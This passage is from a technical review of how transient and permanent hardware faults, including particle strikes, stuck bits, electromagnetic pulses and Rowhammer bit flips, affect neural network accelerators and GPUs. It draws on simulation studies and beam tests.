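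The differences between the three networks are harder to explain. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's low rate on MNIST to its redundancy. Most of LeNet's arithmetic is in its convolutional layers, where a wrong sum corrupts one output among thousands and pooling may discard that output. In a fully connected network, the error reaches every neuron in the next layer.

But almost the same LeNet was 12 times as vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Jonckers and colleagues infer that this less accurate version has narrower margins, so smaller errors can change its answer. This is plausible, but they did not measure the margins. The two versions also have different weights and scale factors, which affect how large an accumulator error is relative to normal values. Comparing images with wide and narrow margins in the same network would test the explanation better.

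Flips in the partial-sum registers did less harm in larger arrays. But a larger array also has more of these registers, so its total failure rate may not be lower.

### Buffers and failure rates

A wrong value in a buffer can do more damage than one in a register because the chip may read the buffered value many times. Li and colleagues studied this in Eyeriss, a research accelerator. They had no circuit design for Eyeriss, so they matched variables in their software to its buffers, which is less exact than register-level simulation.

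Eyeriss has a global buffer that holds the activations passing from one layer to the next. Each processing element has a small filter memory for weights, an image register for activations and a register for partial sums. Li and colleagues injected 3,000 faults into each kind of buffer, using 16-bit fixed-point numbers with five integer bits.

They then calculated failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation:

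$$\mathrm{FIT} = R \times S \times P$$

Here $R$ is the rate of bit flips per megabit, $S$ the size of the component in megabits and $P$ the chance that a flip changes the answer. They set $R$ at 20.49 flips per billion hours. The global buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, and in ConvNet 69.7% of flips there changed the answer, so

$$20.49 \times 6.125 \times 0.697 \approx 87.5$$

One such chip would give a wrong answer about once in 1,300 years. A million cars that each used one for an hour a day would together have about one failure every 11 days.

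| Component | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 69.7% / 87.5 | 0.16% / 0.20 | 0.07% / 0.09 | 0.03% / 0.04 |
| Filter memory | 66.4% / 62.7 | 3.17% / 3.00 | 2.87% / 2.71 | 4.13% / 3.90 |
| Image registers | 70.9% / 3.6 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 28.0% / 2.8 | 0.06% / 0.006 | 0.17% / 0.02 | 0.00% / 0.00 |

(Each cell gives the chance that a flip changes the answer, then the failure rate in FIT.)

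In the three deeper networks, nearly all the failures come from the filter memory. A wrong weight affects every multiplication that uses it until the chip loads a new one. A wrong value in an image register affects one row of a feature map, and a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition.

The size of the values probably helps explain why the global buffer is so much safer. Reuse alone doesn't explain it, since the chip reuses activations too. A flip in this format changes a number by at most 32. If the number is a weight, the chip multiplies the error by activations, which can be as large as 32. If it is an activation, the chip multiplies the error by weights, which are usually well below 1. In ConvNet, whose activations are much smaller, the two buffers were about equally vulnerable.

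For NiN, the filter memory's failure rate is nearly 1,000 times that of the arithmetic latches, because the memory holds far more bits and the chip reuses them. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires the whole chip to stay below 10 FIT. The buffers alone contribute about 157 FIT when the chip runs ConvNet, and between 2.8 and 3.9 FIT when it runs any of the other networks.

The published rates for the filter memory and the registers match a chip with 168 processing elements, the number in the original Eyeriss, but the paper describes a scaled-up version with 1,344. With that many, the filter memory's rate would be eight times as high, about 500 FIT for ConvNet and 24 for AlexNet.

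ConvNet's 70% is also surprisingly high. Only six of the 16 bits are sign or integer bits, so flips in those bits could change the answer in at most 37.5% of cases. Flips in the fraction bits must often have changed the answer too, although Li and colleagues had found such flips harmless in the arithmetic latches.

### Stuck bits

A stuck bit affects every calculation that passes through its circuit, in every layer and for every image. *FLARE* (2026) models a stuck bit in a weight register as a fixed error added to the weight, except when that bit of the loaded weight already matches the stuck value.

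Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, simulated stuck bits in individual logic gates of a 256-by-256 array. Four faulty units out of 65,536 reduced the accuracy of a fully connected speech-recognition network from 74.13% to 39.69%. The stuck bits often affected the high bits of a unit's output, and many of the network's final activations became far too large.

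They then added a circuit that lets the partial sum bypass a faulty unit unchanged, which has the same effect as pruning the unit's weights. With a quarter of all units bypassed, the speech network and an MNIST network lost almost no accuracy. AlexNet was more sensitive, but after retraining it lost only 8% with half of the units bypassed. A network can therefore work without thousands of its multiplications, although it may fail if a few of them give huge results.

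Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (*Late Breaking Result*, 2025) tested NVDLA, an open accelerator design from NVIDIA, on a programmable chip. They forced some of its 64 multipliers to output a constant 0, 1 or −1, and accuracy fell as they did this to more multipliers. Some multipliers affected accuracy more than others, but they found no clear pattern by position. All three constants are tiny for an 18-bit product, so the test is closer to pruning than to a fault that leaves a high bit stuck.

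A bit stuck at 1 usually does more harm than one stuck at 0. Salami and colleagues explain that their registers held 6.5 times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 0 usually had the right value. They also found that a stuck bit did less damage in designs with more processing elements, because each element performed fewer of the calculations.

A bit stuck at 1 can also add errors when its unit has no data to process. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) models a 4-by-4 array in which an idle unit with such a fault keeps sending the bit's value down the column. In general, faults nearer the bottom were more likely to change the output because fewer units came after them. Overflow caused exceptions, as when four copies of a stuck bit worth 256 add up to 1,024, which a 10-bit accumulator stores as zero.

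In some designs, one processing element computes a whole output channel, and a permanent fault there can fix the entire channel at one value. Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, simulated this fault in every channel of a binary CIFAR-10 network that had an accuracy of 84.57% without faults. The worst fault was in the second layer, which has 64 channels, and reduced accuracy to 50.83%. In the two widest layers, which have 512 channels each, no stuck channel reduced accuracy below 84.38%.

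Worn transistors may slow down before they fail completely. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how results then arrive too late for the next clock cycle, so the errors depend on the data and the voltage and don't stay in one fixed bit.

### Control logic

Some registers store memory addresses, layer sizes and signals that control when other circuits act, rather than weights, activations or sums. Li and colleagues left these registers out because they reasoned that the main processor does most of the scheduling.

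He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, included them in a study of NVDLA. For each group of flip-flops, they worked out how many outputs of a convolutional layer a single flip could corrupt:

| What the flip-flops hold | Share of all flip-flops | Outputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Activations entering the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | All that use the activation |
| Weights entering the buffer | 4.8% | A whole channel |
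| Activations leaving the buffer | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weights leaving the buffer | 21.6% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 |
| Global control | 11.3% | Most or all of the layer |

They checked these predictions with 60,000 register-level fault injections. In all 8,262 cases where a fault in a data register corrupted the layer's output, the predicted values matched the simulation exactly. For the 138 local control faults that affected the output, they correctly predicted which output would be wrong but not the value it would take, and used a random value instead.

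A fault in a local control signal that marks a multiplier's result as ready spoils one output. Global control includes the settings for a whole layer, such as the number of filters, and the counters that step through memory. He et al. report that only about 9.5% of faults in global control were masked. When about a tenth of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network's final answer was right only about 15% of the time.

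He and colleagues assume that every fault in NVDLA's global control causes a failure. Global control therefore accounts for the largest part of the chip's failure rate, although it has only 11.3% of the flip-flops. The other 88.7% would contribute as much only if about 13% of their faults caused failures. The total failure rate was 9.5 FIT for Yolo, an object detector, while the researchers calculated a limit of 0.2 FIT for NVDLA's flip-flops in a car. The image classifiers they tested exceeded this limit even with global control fully protected.

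A single control register can account for most of the dangerous faults. In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks on SRAM FPGAs*, Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) flipped each of 6,462 flip-flops in each of the 235 cycles that a small fully connected binary network takes to classify an image. About 95% of the flips had no effect, 2.7% changed the output but not the class, 2.2% crashed the system and 0.12% changed the class.

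In the first layer, 0.45% of flips changed the predicted class, and most of these were in one 32-bit register that holds the addresses of the weights. A fault there makes the circuit read the wrong weights, even though the stored weights are correct. Without that register, the rate falls to 0.04%. Flips in a layer's control logic could also crash the system before that layer had started.

In a systolic array, the damage from a faulty control signal depends partly on where the fault occurs. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, simulated an eight-by-eight array from Gemmini, an open design. Each unit in their set-up keeps the running sum for one output. If a fault clears the signal for valid data, the unit skips one multiplication. A fault in the signal that moves finished sums out of the array does more damage, because the unit replaces its sum with the one from the unit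 above and then passes the false signal down the column. Such a fault can therefore corrupt eight sums if it starts in the top row, but only one if it starts in the bottom row.

Vector processors also have sensitive control circuits. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) links many crashes in a simulated RISC-V design to the signals that coordinate data transfers. Most faults with a visible effect corrupted data without crashing the system, and a single fault could corrupt several outputs.

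### Where software and circuit simulation disagree

Software injection can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. Tonetto and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks and found that a fault changed the predicted class in 0.55% of cases in circuit simulation and 2.98% in software injection. Two of the networks are vision transformers, which had very high software rates. For the eight convolutional networks, the averages were 0.47% and 1.36%, a factor of about three. The software injections overestimated the rate because they did not account for errors that the hardware masks.

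He and colleagues found that flipping single bits in software underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by up to a factor of 25, the opposite of what Tonetto and colleagues found. He's team included faults in global control, which these flips cannot reproduce, while Tonetto's team simulated only the array. Both findings can be true if software flips overstate the harm from faults in data registers and miss most of the harm from faults in control.

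Simulating a complete chip would answer more of these questions, but it is very slow. Tonetto and colleagues needed 76 minutes to run the first convolutional layer of ResNet50 on a full chip with an 8-by-8 array, and about six seconds on the array alone. At 76 minutes each, 3,000 fault injections run one after another would take more than five months. For NVDLA, He and colleagues estimate that getting a statistically reliable failure rate from register-level simulation would take over 100 million processor hours.

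The shortcuts limit what each study can show. Jonckers and colleagues simulated only small networks, and Kundu and colleagues used 4-bit weights. Several studies used networks without convolutional layers, so each weight was used only once per image. Tonetto and colleagues tested full-size networks but left out the memories and address circuits around the array.

The failure rates also depend on measurements from other chips. Li et al. extrapolated their rate of bit flips from an older manufacturing process, while He et al. used a rate for flip-flops that is about 3.7 times as high per bit. Part of any difference between their failure rates therefore comes from these assumed rates rather than from the accelerators' designs.

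## What happens on real chips

In a beam test, researchers place a working chip in a beam of neutrons or protons while it runs a network, and compare its outputs with those of a fault-free run. The test doesn't require a model of the circuits or an assumed rate of bit flips. Any circuit in the beam can fail, including the schedulers and control logic that many simulations leave out. But the researchers see only the outputs, so they can't tell which circuit a particle hit.

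Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested GPUs in a neutron beam at two laboratories, ChipIR in Britain and LANSCE in the United States. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the natural rate at sea level of about 13 per square centimetre per hour. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as eight times, apparently a mistake for the "8 orders of magnitude" in its methods section.

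If $N$ errors occur while $\Phi$ neutrons pass through each square centimetre, the natural failure rate in FIT is

$$\mathrm{FIT} = \frac{N}{\Phi} \times 13 \times 10^9$$

Ten errors in eight hours of beam exposure (about $10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre) would mean 1.3 FIT. The team kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely corrupt the same run. They put the total exposure at more than 380,000 years of natural operation. This looks low, because they tested each network for at least 24 hours, which at the beam intensity above equals about 2.7 million years.

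### What error-correcting memory leaves behind

Kepler, the older of the two GPU designs, ran YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet. Volta ran YOLOv3. Only ResNet is a plain classifier. The others are object detectors, which find and name each object in a picture. For a detector, an error is critical if it makes the network miss an object, report one that isn't there or give one the wrong name.

Both GPUs use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. ECC corrects one wrong bit in a word and stops the program if it finds two. It protects the registers, shared memory and caches, but not the arithmetic units or the schedulers. The study included only errors in the GPU core, so it provides little evidence about weights in main memory.

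| Network | GPU | ECC | Silent errors that were critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | Kepler | Off | 8% |
| YOLOv1 | Kepler | On | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Kepler | Off | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Kepler | On | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit floats | Volta | On | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit floats | Volta | On | 27% |

ECC made silent errors rarer, but a larger share of the remaining ones were critical. How much rarer is unclear, because the paper describes the error rate with ECC as 21% "less" for YOLOv1 and 13.6% "less" for Faster R-CNN, which could mean that the rate fell by those percentages or to them. If YOLOv1 had 100 silent errors without ECC, 8 of them critical, a 21% drop would leave 79. With ECC, 61% of silent errors were critical, or 48 of the 79, so ECC would have made critical errors six times as common. If the rate instead fell *to* 21%, there would be about 13 critical errors. For Faster R-CNN,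 the same reading and starting count give 5 critical errors without ECC and about 3 with it. This reading fits much better with the paper's conclusion that ECC removed many tolerable errors and did little about the critical ones.

Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. ECC increased crashes by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it detects an error it can't correct. The team published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so nobody can compare them with the FIT rates other groups calculated for accelerators.

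### One particle, many wrong values

To learn what the faults looked like, the same team irradiated GPUs running only matrix multiplication, which accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. The positions of the wrong values in the result hint at their origin. In most cases, a single particle corrupted several values, often along a line or in a rectangular block. ECC removed the lines and many of the isolated errors, but not the blocks.

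Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the blocks to faults in the circuits that schedule and synchronise the work. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one fault in a shared circuit can corrupt the results of a whole warp.

They then injected four types of fault into YOLOv3 through its machine instructions, 2,000 of each type for each number format:

| Injected fault | Critical, 32-bit floats | Critical, 16-bit floats |
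|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | About 3% | 6–7% |
| One random value | 39.0% | 26.9% |
| Random values throughout a warp | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| All four types together | 23–27% | 21–24% |

(The first and last rows follow from ratios in the paper, whose wording allows a small range.)

The fourth type set one result in every thread of a warp to zero. It changed the output at all in only 4.0% of cases with 32-bit floats and 13.7% with 16-bit floats.

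The combined rate was 8.66 times the single-flip rate with 32-bit floats and 3.53 times with 16-bit floats. It was close to the beam results of 27% and 21%. Injecting only random values throughout a warp gave about twice the beam figure. The team concludes that injecting only single flips seriously underestimates how often GPU faults are critical, and that a realistic test needs a mixture of fault types.

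The agreement between the injection and beam results is weaker evidence than it looks. The team injected equal numbers of each fault type, but no measurement shows that real faults occur in equal numbers. They also used only video frames on which the beam had already caused critical errors, which may be unusually fragile. The beam figures are shares of silent errors, while the injection figures seem to be shares of all injected faults, including those with no effect. The gap between single flips and the other fault types doesn't depend on the comparison with the beam, because the team injected all four types into the same network in the same way.

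The floating-point format helps explain the gap. A random 32-bit pattern has a 1 in its top exponent bit half the time, and nearly four in ten random patterns represent numbers above a billion in magnitude. A single flip at a random position hits the top exponent bit only one time in 32. Like pruning, setting values to zero did little harm, even across a whole warp. The beam results therefore support the idea that huge values cause most of the damage, but they suggest that real faults on a GPU produce such values far more often than single flips do.

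*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more than three million simulator hours of fault injection into the logic gates of a production-class GPU. Some faults produced NaN, infinity or zero, and faults that flipped bits usually flipped more than one.

These findings matter most for failure rates estimated by flipping one bit in one arithmetic result. The true rates on a GPU may be several times higher, and simulated faults in an accelerator's control logic also suggested that such estimates are too low. Tests that flip bits in stored weights are less affected, because a particle strike or a disturbed memory cell often changes just one bit of a stored number.

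### Newer beam tests

Researchers have recently shifted their tests to hardened networks and to vision transformers, which compare image patches with one another instead of relying on sliding filters.

Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) exposed a ResNet classifier to a radiation beam, for a dose equivalent to more than 570,000 years of natural radiation, and reported the results in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*. The classifier uses the ReLU6 limit and reordered layers that Cavagnero's team had introduced earlier, plus a filter for NaN values, which ReLU6 lets through. The paper's largest reported improvement, a factor of 106, comes from tests that injected faults into machine instructions, not from the beam tests.

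A beam test can help locate the vulnerable parts of a network if researchers run those parts separately. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) did this on a small Google accelerator that computes with 8-bit integers. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but errors in the patch embedding, the step that turns pieces of the image into the network's internal numbers, were the most likely to cause a misclassification. Software injection had shown a similar mismatch in AlexNet's convolutional layers.

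The network that used convolutions in its patch embedding had the lowest error rate of the six tested. Another, with 16 attention heads, had five times the error rate of a smaller version with eight. The paper gives the total exposure as 258 billion years, but the unit seems to be hours, since by the paper's conversion 266 hours of beam equal about 29 million years.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* examines larger transformers, using more than 70 hours of neutron beam testing and more than 600 hours of software fault injection. It covers 12 networks on two NVIDIA GPU designs.

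Silent errors can also outnumber crashes. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a proton test of Google's data-centre TPU running a transformer. Silent errors occurred about once every 14 to 20 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. Memory errors that ECC could not correct occurred about once every 44 rad, and system crashes about once every 5,000 rad. Most of the silent errors came from the core logic and on-chip memory. In the GPU tests, crashes outnumbered silent errors, but the two studies define crashes differently, and the TPU test counted wrong numbers whether or not they changed an answer.

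### Thirty-nine birds in a row

The clearest record of a real fault causing misclassifications comes from *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026). The team ran ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on a programmable chip in a proton beam. The network classified ten CIFAR-10 images repeatedly in random order, in blocks of 100 classifications. The team kept the outputs from 62 blocks, and 42 of those 6,200 classifications were wrong.

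These 42 mistakes came from only two events. In one, a block contained three wrong answers in an unknown order. In the other, the network classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 as "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird.

Nothing else looked wrong. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log showed no related error. The sequence stopped only because the block ended and the software reloaded the chip, as it did after every block. The next block didn't finish, so it isn't clear whether reloading cleared the fault.

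The results rule out a frozen output, because the network would have repeated its last correct answer, "dog". They also rule out all the scores becoming zero, because the software would then have chosen the first class on its list, "airplane". According to the arithmetic, a huge error in one stored number would push every image into the same class, but a corrupted setting or memory address might do the same. Memon and colleagues saved only the predicted classes, so we can't use the scores to identify the cause.

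The team also couldn't tell which component failed. Both events, and all seven interruptions that stopped the program, began under a wide beam that covered the main memory as well as the chip. None began under a narrower beam aimed at the chip. The fault may therefore have been in the memory, which had no ECC, but the team used the wide beam last, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

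The test also shows why researchers should count faults and wrong answers separately. The network misclassified 0.7% of the images, but counting each mistake as a separate fault would overstate the number of faults by a factor of about 20. The estimated fault rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two faults, and its 95% confidence interval spans a factor of 30.

*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports similar sudden failures in a spiking network, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The network classified about 82% of MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy stayed stable in neutron tests of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six tests lasting about four hours. The network was learning during these tests, which may have affected how an error spread.

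### Electromagnetic pulses

An electromagnetic pulse is cheaper than a particle beam, and researchers can aim it. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) held a small coil over a USB accelerator that ran three ImageNet classifiers. In each trial, the accelerator classified 512 images, and the team fired one pulse either one second before classification started or one second after. They ran 256 trials for each combination of network and timing.

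| Network | Pulse | Little or no change | Accuracy fell by 1 to 50 points | Accuracy collapsed until reload | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

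After a collapse, accuracy was below 5%, and the device returned its answers without any warning. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy every time. A pulse could cause a collapse even when the device was idle, so the damage must sometimes have been in stored data. The experiment can't show whether that data was weights, compiled instructions or settings.

The team recorded the raw outputs for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of these, some logits reached the largest value the device could represent, about 1,023, and the network gave every image the same label. The label differed from one collapse to the next, although the pulse settings were the same. This pattern resembles the effect of a huge error in a single number, except that the device's number format limits how far the error can grow.

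In the other ten collapses, the logits stayed within their normal range. The network gave the same answer as the undamaged version for about 23% of the images, and its most common wrong class made up about 8% of its answers. A check for unusually large values would miss these failures if it covered only the logits.

VGG-11 more often lost only part of its accuracy. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its wide fully connected layers can absorb some errors, but they couldn't locate the faults to confirm this. Pulses aimed at two spots about 7 mm apart produced most of the wrong answers, while pulses between those spots mainly made the device fail. This would make sense if the control circuits were in the middle of the chip, but Intel has not published the chip's layout.

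The team chose a spot and a voltage that produced many wrong answers, so the percentages don't show how often such faults occur in ordinary use. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before the network ran, only three caused a clear collapse. All the results come from one device, and the team did not run an equally long test without pulses.

### Flipped bits in real memory

Rowhammer attacks test the predictions about bit position more directly, because researchers can find out which bit flipped. *GPUHammer* reports eight flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with ECC turned off. The researchers used four of them, each from 0 to 1, to attack five ImageNet networks with 16-bit weights.

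Two of these four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. Each reduced the accuracy of all five networks, which had been between 57% and 80%, to 0.12% or less, about the level of guessing. The other two hit fraction bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Simulated flips had shown the same contrast.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts for each network and flip, with a different weight corrupted each time. Fewer attempts were enough for most networks. For one of the top-exponent flips, the average relative loss of accuracy was about 20% for the worst of two attempts and more than 99% for the worst of eight.

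The damage also depended on the number format. None of the bit flips the researchers found in this GPU fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float, which limited the damage to 32-bit networks. The same faulty memory cell can therefore be dangerous to a network stored in one format and almost harmless if the network is stored in another.

Memory flips seem to cause fewer crashes than particle strikes on a GPU. In the simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, the program crashed in six of 300 runs. Most of the program's memory held weights, which don't cause crashes when corrupted, whereas a particle beam also hits the circuits that keep the program running.

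ECC would have corrected the single flips in the A6000. Turning it on used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. According to *GPUThor* (2026), ECC was enough to stop earlier GPU attacks, which produced only tens of flips per memory bank. The paper presents a stronger attack aimed at GPUs with ECC turned on.

### Faults in everyday use

Large computing companies have found chips that silently give wrong results in normal use. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) cites reports of such faults in *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, and *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), by Zheng and colleagues, which covers defective GPUs used to train language models. Meta published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* in 2021, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) also covers language model training.

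These reports concern processors and the training of language models, not image classifiers in use. None is known to trace a misclassified image to a fault in a particular circuit. Such a case would be hard to find. The ResNet50 in the GPU memory attack mislabels about a fifth of its test images even on fault-free hardware, so one more wrong label would not reveal a fault. To detect the fault, an engineer would have to run the same image again on a fault-free chip and get a different answer.
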